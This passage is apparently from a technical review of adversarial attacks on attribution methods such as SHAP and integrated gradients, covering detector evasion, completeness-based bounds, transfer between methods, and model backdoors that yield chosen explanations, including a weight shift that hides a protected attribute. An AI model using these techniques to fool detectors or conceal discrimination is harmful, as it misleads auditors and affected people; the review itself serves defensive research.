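The experiment used CIFAR-10, a ResNet classifier and a budget of 0.1. The attack first ran ordinary PGD, then added a penalty on the distance between the adversarial image's attributions and the clean image's. Other versions penalised the distance between the images' logits, or both distances. Each version fooled the classifier on all 1,000 images.

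| Attack | Detector's AUC | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.98 | 0.065 |
| PGD with attribution penalty | 0.75 | 26.21 |
| PGD with logit penalty | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| PGD with both penalties | 0.69 | 28.33 |

The attribution penalty made the detector much less effective and the perturbation only slightly longer, with an $L_2$ length of 2.8 compared with 2.6. But the logit penalty weakened the detector almost as much in about an eightieth of the time, so an attacker may not need to target the explanation to evade this kind of detector more often.

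Bhusal and colleagues call the remaining performance competitive and note that the manipulated maps overlapped the clean ones by only 43% (intersection over union). They conclude that integrated gradients are hard to imitate. I'm less convinced that an AUC of 0.69 is close to the worst case. The detector measures how the map responds to noise, but the attack only pulls the map towards the clean one. An attacker who optimised the response to noise directly, averaging over many draws, might push the AUC lower.

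On the same images, the AUC of a version of ML-LOO that uses integrated gradients and needs no training fell from 0.68 to 0.59, even though the attack wasn't aimed at it. Bhusal and colleagues write that all the detectors did considerably worse on these images, but in their own figures two improved, from 0.13 to 0.54 and from 0.14 to 0.35.

It is uncertain whether integrated gradients are a good stand-in for SHAP here. GradientSHAP averages integrated gradients over many references, so the attacks should be similar, but the extra randomness makes the map noisier for both attacker and detector. The choice of explanation method seems to matter. According to Bhusal and colleagues, Vardhan, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *ExAD* that an attacker could fool a detector by imitating clean maps from layer-wise relevance propagation or guided backpropagation, but that integrated gradients resisted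 this better.

*ViTGuard* (2024) describes a detector for vision transformers that reconstructs a partly masked image and compares the network's attention (the weights that determine how much each patch draws on the others) before and after. The paper also tests an attack that adds terms for these differences to C&W's loss. This resembles the C&W form of the SHAP attack, although attention isn't an attribution. The attack fooled the undefended classifier on 55.8% of CIFAR-100 images, and on 6.7% once the detector was rejecting 5% of clean images. The 55.8% figure makes this result less reassuring for detectors. C&W normally succeeds almost every time, so the added terms or the random masking had probably weakened the attack severely before the detector played any part.

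The closest precedent is the re-examination of Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI), another detector based on interpretability, and the results should make defenders cautious. AmI identifies the neurons that matter for recognising a face, strengthens them in a copy of the network, and rejects any image that the copy and the original classify differently. In *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, Carlini (2019) found that untargeted attacks reduced AmI's detection rate to 0%, below the 9.9% of clean images that it wrongly rejected. *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) reports that AmI can still detect Carlini's attack if AmI's settings are changed, but also finds that it is very sensitive to those settings. An attacker who knew the new settings could adapt to them.

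More recent work suggests that detectors remain vulnerable even when their designers prepare for such attacks. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network, which doesn't use SHAP values, to check the classifier's answers. They trained it on adversarial examples built to fool both networks. On CIFAR-10, with a threshold that rejected about 5% of clean images, it still accepted 57% of successful PGD examples and 96% of those from a C&W-style $L_2$ attack. There is no obvious reason to expect a detector that reads SHAP values, without such training, to do better.

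### Attacks that use SHAP values to choose features

Several papers describe "SHAP attacks" that use SHAP values to choose which features to change, but these attacks aren't designed to keep the explanation stable.

Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*, change only pixels that have large SHAP values and are either very bright or very dark. They shift each one towards the middle of the range in proportion to its SHAP value. The attack caused more errors than an iterative version of FGSM on three of four datasets (for example, 73% against 52% on animal faces) and fewer on the fourth (89% against 98%). The comparison is loose because Mollard and colleagues matched the attacks by how visible the changes looked to them rather than by a norm.

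This is nearly the opposite of Watson and Al Moubayed's proposal. In the three-feature model, the first feature has by far the largest SHAP value, so an attack guided by SHAP values would concentrate on it, while an attack that minimises SHAP distance would change that feature the least. A SHAP-based detector might therefore catch images from the guided attack more easily, although Mollard and colleagues compared only misclassification.

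*MISLEAD* (Khazanchi, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to tabular data. The attack computes SHAP values across a dataset, such as bank customers described by 20 features, to learn whether high or low values of each feature favour each class. It then pushes the features of a chosen record in the directions that favour the wrong class, and uses binary search to find the smallest budget that changes the label. Like ordinary C&W, this search minimises the change in the features and puts no limit on the change in the SHAP values.

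## How little can attributions change when the label flips?

If an explanation method satisfies completeness, the changes in a class's attributions, added up over all features, must be at least as large as the change in that class's score. An attacker therefore can't flip the label and leave exact SHAP values or integrated gradients untouched, provided the attributions explain the same score before and after the attack. But this sets only a minimum for the total change, so the attacker can still choose how to spread it over the features. The minimum also doesn't apply to several common ways of showing or comparing attribution maps.

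### From completeness to a minimum change

With a fixed reference $r$, the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(r)$ for the clean input and to $f(x') - f(r)$ for the perturbed one. Subtracting one from the other cancels the reference:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \big[\phi_i(x') - \phi_i(x)\big] = f(x') - f(x)$$

The absolute values of a set of numbers add up to at least as much as the numbers themselves, so

$$\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert_1 \ \ge\ \lvert f(x') - f(x) \rvert$$

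In the three-feature model, the score has to fall from 0.6 to 0 before the label can flip, so the SHAP values must change by at least 0.6 in $L_1$ distance. This holds for every perturbation that flips the label and any fixed reference $r$. If the reference depends on the input (a blurred copy of the image, for example), its score can change too, so the attributions need not change by as much as $f$ does.

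The actual change equals the minimum only when no attribution rises while another falls. For example, with a zero reference, the function that returns the larger of two features has integrated gradients of (0.6, 0) at the input (0.6, 0.5) and (0, 0.6) at (0.5, 0.6). The output is 0.6 at both inputs, so the minimum is zero, but the $L_1$ change is 1.2.

Chen, Wu and colleagues point out in *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) that a plain sum of attributions can stay small because large changes cancel out. For one-layer networks with a suitable loss, they prove that the largest $L_1$ attribution and the largest plain sum are equal under an $L_\infty$ budget, but this is not guaranteed for deeper networks.

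### ADV²'s version of the limit

Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for integrated gradients, which they use to explain why gradient-based maps resisted ADV² better than the others. They consider a two-class model whose output $f$ is the probability of the positive class, and an attacker who wants to raise it. They compute the integrated gradients of $x'$ with the original input $x$ as the reference:

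$$\Delta m_i = (x'_i - x_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x + \alpha(x' - x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

These values sum to $f(x') - f(x)$, so the rise in probability can't exceed $\lVert \Delta m \rVert_1$.

But $\Delta m$ is a stand-in for the difference between the two maps a user would see, which Zhang and colleagues considered hard to quantify directly. The two are equal for a linear model but can differ greatly otherwise. For the larger-of-two function, $\Delta m$ is (−0.05, 0.05), with an $L_1$ size of 0.1, while the visible maps differ by 1.2. The limit doesn't require the stand-in, since completeness with a fixed reference gives the same inequality for the visible maps.

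Zhang and colleagues add that the limit doesn't rule out effective attacks. An attack succeeds if the output changes enough to flip the label and the map changes by less than the checker's threshold. If the label flips after a change of 0.6 and the threshold is 1.0, an attack can meet both conditions. Their version of the limit is especially easy to satisfy because a probability can rise by at most 1, which requires an average change of only 0.00002 per pixel in a map of 50,000 pixels.

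### Comparing the maps of both classes

A classifier with several logits gives the attacker another way out. The label flips if the new class's logit rises past the old one's, and the old class's logit, along with its map, can stay exactly where it was. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, prevent this by comparing two pairs of maps. Write $\phi^c$ for the map of class $c$, $y$ for the original label and $t$ for the new one. Their bound is

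$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\lVert \phi^y(x') - \phi^y(x) \rVert_1 + \lVert \phi^t(x') - \phi^t(x) \rVert_1\Big) \ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_y(x) - z_t(x)\big)$$

The right side is half the gap between the two logits on the clean image, so it doesn't depend on the perturbation. The proof has three steps:

1. By completeness, the map for $t$ changes by at least the rise in $z_t$.
2. In the same way, the map for $y$ changes by at least the fall in $z_y$.
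3. The label flips only if the rise and the fall together close the gap, so the two changes add up to at least $z_y(x) - z_t(x)$.

This holds when the model labels $x$ as $y$ and $x'$ as $t$, and each class's attributions sum to its logit. If they sum to an increasing function of the logit instead, it still holds, with the gap on the right taken between the transformed logits.

The proof gives a slightly stronger bound than the one stated. The minimum change in the maps increases by half of the new class's final lead, so a confident wrong label requires a larger change than one that wins narrowly.

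*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves a related result that doesn't depend on an explanation method. For any classifier, a label can flip only if the logits move by an $L_2$ distance of at least the margin divided by $\sqrt{2}$. From logits of (2, 1, 0), the shortest route is to lower the first and raise the second by 0.5 each, a distance of 0.71. The limit on attributions also arises because the logits have to move, and completeness means the attribution maps must change with them.

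*A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) uses completeness in the other direction, to identify perturbations that can't flip the label. It assumes that the attributions change linearly within the norm ball. The slopes of the attributions then add up to the slopes of the logits, and the label stays the same as long as the extrapolated gap between the logits is positive. In the three-feature model, that means the score must fall by less than 0.6. A ReLU network meets the assumption only if the ball stays within one of its linear pieces.

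### How much did the maps change in practice?

Boopathy and colleagues built an attack to flip the label while changing the attribution maps as little as they could. It uses PGD within an $L_\infty$ budget to minimise the average $L_1$ change in the two classes' maps plus a C&W-style penalty on the logits. A bisection search lowers the penalty's weight until the label no longer flips, which gives the map term as much influence as possible. They also ran versions that used the $L_2$ norm or only the original class's map.

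The table shows the change that remained, averaged over test images. Boopathy and colleagues divided each map's change by the range of the clean map, so the figures are in different units from the bound. (Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into broader ones.)

| Dataset | Explanation method | $L_1$, original class only | $L_1$, both classes | $L_2$, both classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
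| MNIST | CAM | 3.07 | 3.27 | 0.57 |
| MNIST | Integrated gradients | 6.36 | 6.79 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | CAM | 1.95 | 2.50 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated gradients | 4.95 | 4.98 | 0.13 |
| Restricted ImageNet | CAM | 49.3 | 62.0 | 2.60 |

For CAM, the two-class $L_1$ change was also the least affected by a larger budget. Increasing the budget by 10% changed it by 0.2 to 0.5%, compared with 0.8 to 1.5% when the attack had to preserve only the original class's map. For integrated gradients, the two-class $L_2$ change was affected even less than the $L_1$ change. Boopathy and colleagues conclude that it is hard to create an adversarial example without noticeably changing the explanation, provided the change is measured the right way.

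The bound can't be the whole reason, because it allows the original class's map to stay the same, yet attacks that targeted only that map still produced changes 78 to 99% as large as the two-class figure. Perhaps the classes share so many of the network's internal features that raising one logit disturbs both maps, or perhaps the attack was too weak to find the best perturbation. The second possibility matters most for integrated gradients. Boopathy and colleagues don't mention smoothing the activations, and without smoothing, an attack on a ReLU network misses part of the slope.

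They checked the bound more directly on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks by comparing the distributions of the change in the maps and of the minimum. The median change was 9.82 on MNIST, against a median minimum of 8.11, and 4.36 on CIFAR-10, against 3.54, so the changes were about 20% above the minimum. (The table labels the row of minimums "classification margin", and if those figures are the full gap instead of half of it, the changes were about 2.4 times the minimum.) The theorem guarantees that the changes exceed the minimum, so this result isn't evidence for the theorem, but it does show how close the changes come to the minimum.

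The minimum also varies a lot between images. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.52 at the tenth percentile and 8.43 at the ninetieth, so the limit offers little protection to images that start near the decision boundary.

### Spreading the change across features

The table compares ways to bring the three-feature model to the boundary, at a score of 0. The rows below C&W minimise the $L_2$ change in SHAP values under different $L_\infty$ budgets:

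| Attack | Changes in SHAP values | $L_1$ change in SHAP values | $L_2$ change in SHAP values | $L_2$ change in features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | (−0.457, −0.114, −0.029) | 0.6 | 0.472 | 0.262 |
| Budget 0.171 | (−0.343, −0.171, −0.086) | 0.6 | 0.393 | 0.297 |
| Budget 0.2 | (−0.3, −0.2, −0.1) | 0.6 | 0.374 | 0.320 |
| Budget 0.3 | (−0.225, −0.225, −0.15) | 0.6 | 0.352 | 0.392 |
| No budget | (−0.2, −0.2, −0.2) | 0.6 | 0.346 | 0.458 |

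All five attacks change the attributions by the same $L_1$ amount, which is the minimum. Under $L_1$, an attacker gains nothing from replacing C&W's feature distance with a SHAP distance, because C&W already moves every attribution in the same direction. The SHAP distance helps only under $L_2$, which is smaller for many small changes than for a few large ones with the same total.

C&W mostly changes the first feature, which lowers the score the most per unit of change. Minimising the SHAP distance splits the fall in the score evenly between the features, so those with smaller weights have to change more. This gives the perturbation $\delta = (-0.1, 0.2, -0.4)$. Compared with C&W, the $L_2$ change in SHAP values is 27% smaller and the $L_2$ change in features is 75% larger.

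A smaller budget limits this shift. At 0.171, the smallest budget that can flip the label, the attacker must change every feature by the full amount allowed and so has no choice of perturbation.

The smallest $L_2$ change that completeness allows is $\lvert f(x') - f(x) \rvert / \sqrt{n}$, which occurs when the change in score is split evenly across all $n$ features. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 input values, so a 10-point fall in the score requires an $L_2$ change of only 0.026. An actual attack would need a larger change, since many pixels have weights too small to contribute an equal share within the perturbation budget. In Boopathy and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, which fit this pattern, integrated gradients, with values for thousands of inputs, changed twice as much as the much coarser CAM maps under $L_1$ but about a third as much under $L_2$.

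### What escapes the limit

**Explaining the winning class.** Most systems show the map for whichever class the model predicts, so the user compares $\phi^y(x)$ with $\phi^t(x')$. If the new winner's logit rises to the old winner's level, the two maps can have the same sum, and completeness does not require the displayed map to change. In the earlier CAM example, the displayed map stayed at (3, 1) while the label changed from A to B, even though the map for A changed by 2 and the map for B by 3. The average of these changes, 2.5, equals the minimum from Boopathy and colleagues' proof when the new class's lead is included.

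Many programs rescale an attribution map before displaying it, which hides any change in its overall size. Suppose an attacker multiplies every feature in the three-feature example by 0.4, giving the input (0.2, 0.08, 0.16). The score falls to 0 and the SHAP values shrink from (1.0, −0.2, 0.2) to (0.4, −0.08, 0.08). The $L_1$ distance between the two maps is 0.84, but they become identical if each is scaled so that its absolute values sum to 1.

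The lower bound on the $L_1$ change in attributions implies only a weak bound under $L_2$ and none for rank-based measures. All five attacks in the table preserve the order of the features by SHAP value, so the rank correlation is 1. The precision-recall score that Wang and colleagues used for time series also depends only on order, so completeness alone doesn't prevent their attack from achieving a perfect score.

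**Approximate SHAP values.** If a sampled map doesn't add up to its correct sum, the guaranteed minimum change shifts by the size of the error. With errors of up to 0.1 in each map, the minimum in the example falls from 0.6 to 0.4. GradientSHAP has such errors. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP doesn't, because it forces the attributions to add up exactly, even when the individual values are inaccurate. Estimating each feature's SHAP value separately doesn't guarantee an exact sum. Sampling noise rarely helps the attacker, because it usually makes two maps look more different.

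**Methods without completeness.** In the three-feature model, the gradient map is (2, 1, 0.5) at every input, so it doesn't change when the label flips. Sarpong and Commey list SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM among the other methods that lack completeness. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation satisfy completeness, so the limit applies to them.

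### What a detector can rely on

If a detector has the clean input and computes exact, unscaled maps for both classes, the limit guarantees that a flipped label comes with a measurable change in the maps. Comparing the logits would reveal the same change with far less computation, because the maps' sums equal the logits minus a constant. The only information a map adds is how the score is divided among the features, which completeness doesn't determine.

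Most detectors, including Watson and Al Moubayed's, have no clean copy of the input to compare with. After the SHAP-minimising attack, the three-feature example has SHAP values of (0.8, −0.4, 0). These sum to 0.4, the same as for any genuine input with a score of 0, so the total doesn't reveal the attack. The detector has to recognise an unusual pattern in the values, and the limit doesn't guarantee that there is one.

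Under this limit, the attacker must change the attributions more to produce a confident error. An input that barely crosses the boundary needs the smallest change, but its narrow margin could itself arouse suspicion. To push the score from 0.6 to −0.6, so that the wrong label has the same margin the right one had, the attacker has to change the SHAP values by at least 1.2 in $L_1$ distance, twice the minimum needed to flip the label.

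## Does an attack on one explanation method work on another?

An attack on one explanation method usually works only in part on another. When Zhang and colleagues kept one method's map close to the original, the other methods' maps often changed about as much as under an ordinary attack, although the attack transferred clearly better between a few pairs of methods. Weak transfer helps a defender, because an attacker who doesn't know which method the defender will use has to guess. But most of the evidence concerns attackers who optimised against a single method. Attackers can also include several methods in the objective, or change the model instead of the input.

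An attacker who needs an attack to transfer may know the model but not the explanation method, know the method but have to work on a substitute model, or know neither. If the model stays the same, an image that fools the classifier still fools it whichever method explains the result, so only the attack's effect on the explanation map can fail to transfer. If the model changes, the effects on both the label and the map have to transfer.

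The aim of the attack also matters. Changing a second method's map is easy because random noise alone changes many maps, so a test of this aim needs noise as a baseline. Preserving a second method's map is harder because the map has to stay close to one particular pattern while the label flips, and perturbations that flip the label tend to disturb it. A test of this second aim needs plain PGD as a baseline.

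### Preserved maps on one model

Zhang and colleagues used ADV² to make images that attack one explanation method, then explained those images with the other three, using ResNet-50 throughout. The table gives the average distance from the clean map, so lower numbers mean the map was better preserved.

| Images explained with | Plain PGD | Built against gradients | Built against CAM | Built against mask search | Built against RTS |
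|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Mask search | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that transferability "seems low" and that the transferred maps are about as poor as PGD's. That is fair overall, but of the 12 cross-method pairs, six did better than PGD, one did equally well and five did worse. The source method made a large difference. Images built against CAM did better than PGD under all three other methods, while those built against the mask search did worse under all three.

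Attacks transferred best from CAM to mask search. On mask search, PGD left a distance of 0.28 and a direct attack left 0.09, so a transferred attack could reasonably be expected to reduce the distance by at most 0.19. Images made to attack CAM reduced it by 0.10, about half of that maximum. The corresponding share was 43% from CAM to RTS, 42% from RTS to mask search and 29% from RTS to CAM.

In the gradient row, attacks that targeted other methods produce distances of 0.09 to 0.12. This doesn't show that the attacks transfer, because PGD produces a distance of 0.10 in that row without targeting an explanation. Distances are therefore comparable only within a row.

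The strangest entry is 0.74, for mask-search images explained by RTS. RTS maps are nearly binary, so roughly three quarters of the pixels must have switched between highlighted and not highlighted, more than three times as many as under PGD. It isn't clear why, but this suggests that keeping one method's map fixed can cause another's to change.

### Changed maps on one model

Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, tested whether attacks that keep the prediction transfer between explanation methods. They applied Dombrowski and colleagues' attack, which makes one image's explanation map resemble another's, to VGG-16 with gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and integrated gradients.

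For each of 100 images, they plotted how much closer the attack brought the map to its target under the attacked method and under a different one. If the attack transferred perfectly, every point would lie on the diagonal. When they attacked guided backpropagation and then explained the images with LRP, the attack was less successful under LRP for most images. They give similar plots for other pairs of methods but no averages, so the pairs can't be ranked from these results.

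This attack must produce a chosen map, a much stricter requirement than producing any different map. Attackers get better results when any change will do. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022) describes attacks that altered texts to change the explanations one method gave for one classifier. The altered texts were then tested on other architectures and other explanation methods. They changed explanations more than a baseline attack did, but less than direct attacks did.

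### X-Shift: a claim of wide transfer

Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, report that an attack called X-Shift transfers strongly across both models and explanation methods. It targets CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors in a shared space and labels an image with the text whose vector is most similar to the image's. CLIP splits the image into patches, and the similarity between each patch's vector and a text's vector gives a map of where the image matches the text. X-Shift attacks this map, which serves as the explanation.

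The attacker picks an irrelevant target text, such as "ground" for a picture of a bench. With $s_i$ as the similarity between patch $i$ and the target text, $P$ patches in total and $T$ as the set of the $K$ most similar ones, the main term of the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{map}} = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i \in T} s_i + \frac{\alpha}{P - K} \sum_{i \notin T} s_i$$

Minimising it concentrates the target text's map on a few patches. Three more terms keep the original label, make the target text beat other texts in each patch, and control how concentrated the map is. After every signed gradient step, the attack keeps only the largest pixel changes and clips the image to its valid range. (Two signs in the published formulas seem to be misprints. As printed, the update would raise the loss, and minimising the last term would spread the map out.)

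Each step of the attack uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. In practice, computing this gradient requires the model's weights, which anyone can get for the public CLIP models. Babadi and Karimipour nevertheless call the attack grey-box and write that it needs no access to the model's parameters.

The table shows transfer between three versions of CLIP, measured as the intersection over union of the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack. A lower figure means a more successful attack.

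| Images built on | ViT-L/14 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Images built on ViT-B/32 transferred best, and changed ViT-B/16's maps almost as much as they changed ViT-B/32's own. Images built on ViT-L/14 transferred worst. An overlap of 0.86 between two sets of equal size means they share 92% of their patches, so very little changed. Without a comparison with random noise, it is hard to tell how much of even the larger changes came from the attack's design.

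An experiment that removed parts of the loss adds to this doubt. The overlap was 0.79 with the full loss, 0.82 with the main term alone, and 0.72 with only the terms for the label and for the target text's lead in each patch. By Babadi and Karimipour's own measure, the map changed most without the main term, although they read these figures as evidence that this term drives the change.

The evidence that the label stayed the same is also weak. For most tests, the paper reports only the largest change in any label's probability, which never exceeded 0.004. But in its comparison with FGSM and PGD, attacks that flipped the label changed the largest probability by only 0.0014 to 0.0061, so a change of 0.004 doesn't rule out a different label. That comparison does confirm that X-Shift left the label unchanged, but only in two cases.

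Babadi and Karimipour give only pictures, not measurements, as evidence of transfer across explanation methods. They took images built to attack ViT-B/16's similarity map and explained them with three other methods: Score-CAM, which weights a network's activation grids by how much each one raises the score when used as a mask; RISE, which averages random masks weighted by the score of the masked image; and a gradient-based method. On all three datasets, the maps look different after the attack. But they note that these methods give diffuse, unreliable maps for CLIP even on clean images, so the differences could reflect general instability and don't justify calling the transfer "strong".

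### A new model and a new method together

An attack is hardest when the attacker knows neither the classifier nor the explanation method. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this case with TSEF, their attack on time series. They independently trained two transformer classifiers, one paired with the explanation method TimeX and the other with its successor, TimeX++. They then built attacks on one pair and ran them on the other. The table shows how well the resulting maps matched the reference explanation on LowVar, the only dataset in this test. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, and a higher score means a more successful attack.

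| Explanation method shown | Attack | Built on the same pair | Built on the other pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeX | PGD | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| TimeX | ADV² | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| TimeX | TSEF | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| TimeX++ | PGD | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| TimeX++ | ADV² | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| TimeX++ | TSEF | 0.85 | 0.42 |

TSEF's scores fell by half when its attacks were transferred, and it kept a little over a quarter of its lead over PGD. ADV² kept slightly less of its lead. The labels transferred better than the maps. Transferred attacks produced the target label 65 to 68% of the time, compared with about 84% for TSEF's direct attacks.

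So some ability to imitate an explanation transfers, but the result wouldn't look convincing. Small random changes to the same series left scores of 0.63 for TimeX and 0.79 for TimeX++, far above those of any transferred attack. Because the classifier and the explanation method changed together, we can't tell from this test how much of the loss was due to each. TimeX and TimeX++ are also closely related, so attacks may transfer less well between less similar methods.

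Work on ordinary attacks suggests that the attacker could improve the label half of the problem by choosing a better substitute model. Awad and colleagues used an attack called MIG, which replaces PGD's gradient with integrated gradients and adds momentum. On ImageNet with a budget of 16/255, examples built on adversarially trained substitutes cut the accuracy of other adversarially trained models to 13% on average, compared with 48% for examples built on ordinary substitutes. They didn't measure whether the explanation maps stayed intact.

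The MIG paper attributes the attack's transfer between architectures to the fact that integrated gradients always gives the same attributions for two networks that compute the same function. This can be at most part of the reason, because separately trained networks don't compute the same function.

### What might decide whether an attack transfers?

Two explanation methods could respond alike because they read the same gradients, because they read the same internal layers, or because both satisfy completeness. A small example helps to compare gradients with completeness. Take again the function that returns the larger of two features, with a zero reference:

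| Input | Output | Gradient map | Integrated gradients | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.5), original | 0.6 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0) | (0.35, 0.25) |
| (0.5, 0.6) | 0.6 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.6) | (0.25, 0.35) |
| (0.6, 0.1) | 0.6 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0) | (0.55, 0.05) |

Swapping the two feature values reverses both the gradient map and the integrated gradients. The $L_1$ change in the integrated gradients is twice their total, while the change in the SHAP values is only a third of theirs. Lowering the second feature to 0.1 leaves the gradient map and integrated gradients exactly the same but changes the SHAP values by two thirds of their total.

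Integrated gradients and SHAP both satisfy completeness, but that doesn't help here because completeness fixes only the sum of each map. Integrated gradients and the gradient map are built from the same gradients, which matters more in this example.

On real networks, though, Rieger and Hansen found that attacks transferred poorly between four explanation methods, even though all four pass a signal backwards from the output. Each method processes that signal by its own rules. Rieger and Hansen suspected that attacks exploit places where the gradient varies sharply over short distances. If so, a perturbation tuned to one method's sharp changes would have no particular effect on another's.

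The ADV² table gives some support to the idea that attacks transfer between explanation methods because the methods share layers. CAM uses the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, and RTS uses a ResNet trained on ImageNet as its encoder. Attacks on either method transferred to the other better than PGD did. But images made to attack CAM also transferred to the mask search, which uses no internal layers. Perhaps a perturbation that puts the late-layer evidence in the right place also affects which regions matter when they are removed. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, for example by attacking the layer itself and checking every method that depends on it.

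Transfer should also depend on how nonlinear the network is between the reference and the input. On a linear model, integrated gradients and SHAP give identical maps when they use the same fixed reference, so an attack on one transfers perfectly to the other.

A brief search found no test of whether an attack on SHAP values also works on other explanation methods. Such a test would be directly relevant to Watson and Al Moubayed's proposal. An attacker would probably optimise against GradientSHAP, which is an average of integrated gradients, while a checker might compute SHAP values by sampling. The third row of the example shows how a perturbation could change one considerably and leave the other unchanged.

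### Attacking several methods at once

Weak transfer says little about an attacker who knows that several methods are in use. Plain PGD images had a CAM distance of 0.22, and ADV² reduced it to 0.05 once CAM was part of the objective. In the same way, images that fool one method by optimisation and another only by luck don't show that no image fools both. The attacker can add a term for each of $J$ methods:

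$$\min_{x'}\ \ell_{\text{pred}}(x') + \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_j \lVert \phi^{(j)}(x') - \phi^{(j)}(x) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Attacking several explanation methods at once takes more computation and requires balancing $J$ weights, and the loss terms may push the same pixel in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues proposed showing several complementary explanations as a defence and recognised that an attacker could respond by targeting them all together, but they left both to later work.

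Rieger and Hansen tested a related defence, which scales each method's map to sum to 1 and then averages the maps. They support it with an identity. Let $E_j$ be the map from method $j$, $\bar{E}$ the average map and $E^*$ a hypothetical true explanation. Then

$$\frac{1}{J} \sum_j \lVert E_j - E^* \rVert_2^2 = \lVert \bar{E} - E^* \rVert_2^2 + \frac{1}{J} \sum_j \lVert E_j - \bar{E} \rVert_2^2$$

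The last term can't be negative, so the average map's squared error is never larger than the average of the individual methods' squared errors. It can still be larger than the best method's. The identity is about accuracy, not how hard the average map is to attack.

In the experiment, the attacker had full knowledge of the mixture of gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP, and again tried to copy another image's map. The first two columns of numbers show how much the attack increased the similarity to the target, and the last shows how much it changed the image.

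| Map under attack | Gain in correlation | Gain in top-10% overlap | Mean squared change to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.0027 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.0110 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.0047 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.0102 |
| Average of three methods | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.0013 |

Averaging made the attack less effective, but a gain of 0.54 in correlation is still large. The comparison is also uneven, because the attack altered the image only half as much for the average map as for gradients, and about an eighth as much as for guided backpropagation. Rieger and Hansen take the small change as a further sign of robustness, but it could equally mean that the attack stopped before using as large a perturbation as the others. A fairer test would give every attack the same perturbation budget and run each until it stopped improving.

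In another test, the attacker tried to remove all relevance from a square in the middle of the image. The average map kept 31% of the relevance there, compared with about 20% for gradients and integrated gradients and 2% for guided backpropagation and LRP. Averaging helped here too, but the attacker still removed more than two thirds of the square's relevance.

Averaging the maps from different explanation methods can hide changes that showing the maps side by side would reveal. Suppose two methods both give the clean map (0.5, 0.5). If an attack changes them to (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), the average is still (0.5, 0.5). Preserving the average is therefore easier for an attacker than preserving each map. But side-by-side maps often disagree even on clean images, so a checker needs to know how much disagreement is normal.

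Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, also consider a defender who keeps the method secret or picks one at random. If four methods are equally likely and attacks do not transfer between them, an attack built for one method would succeed a quarter of the time. This protects against an attacker who must choose one method, but not against one who can fool all four at once.

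### Attacks that alter the model

Attacks that change the model's weights seem to transfer to more explanation methods than attacks that change the input. In 2019, Heo and colleagues retrained a network so that it kept its accuracy but gave misleading explanations, for example by swapping the explanation maps of two classes. Rieger and Hansen report that this attack generalised to every explanation method considered.

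Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network so that a small square in the corner of an image triggered a chosen label and a chosen explanation map. This worked for gradient maps, Grad-CAM and a method based on LRP. The trigger produced the chosen label every time, and accuracy on images without it stayed within half a percentage point of the original 91.9%. Noppel and colleagues trained a separate network against each method, so the results show that each method is vulnerable but don't show whether one altered network can fool all three.

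One reason to expect wider transfer is that the attacker can change millions of weights in a large network. No budget like $\varepsilon$ limits these changes, since users see only whether the model still performs well. The altered model can also give different outputs for inputs that never occur in practice, and those outputs affect most explanation methods.

The three-feature model shows how. Suppose that the first and third features are always equal in real data. An attacker can then move all the weight from the first to the third without changing any real prediction:

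$$2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3 - 0.4 \quad \longrightarrow \quad -x_2 + 2.5x_3 - 0.4$$

At the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.5), the original and altered models both give a score of 0.65. The gradient map changes from (2, 1, 0.5) to (0, 1, 2.5). Integrated gradients and SHAP values with a zero reference both change from (1, −0.2, 0.25) to (0, −0.2, 1.25). All three methods now assign zero to the first feature for every input, and their explanations of the altered model are correct. If the first feature is a protected attribute such as sex and the third is a stand-in for it, the altered model discriminates exactly as before.

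## What makes explanations harder to attack, and how is that tested?

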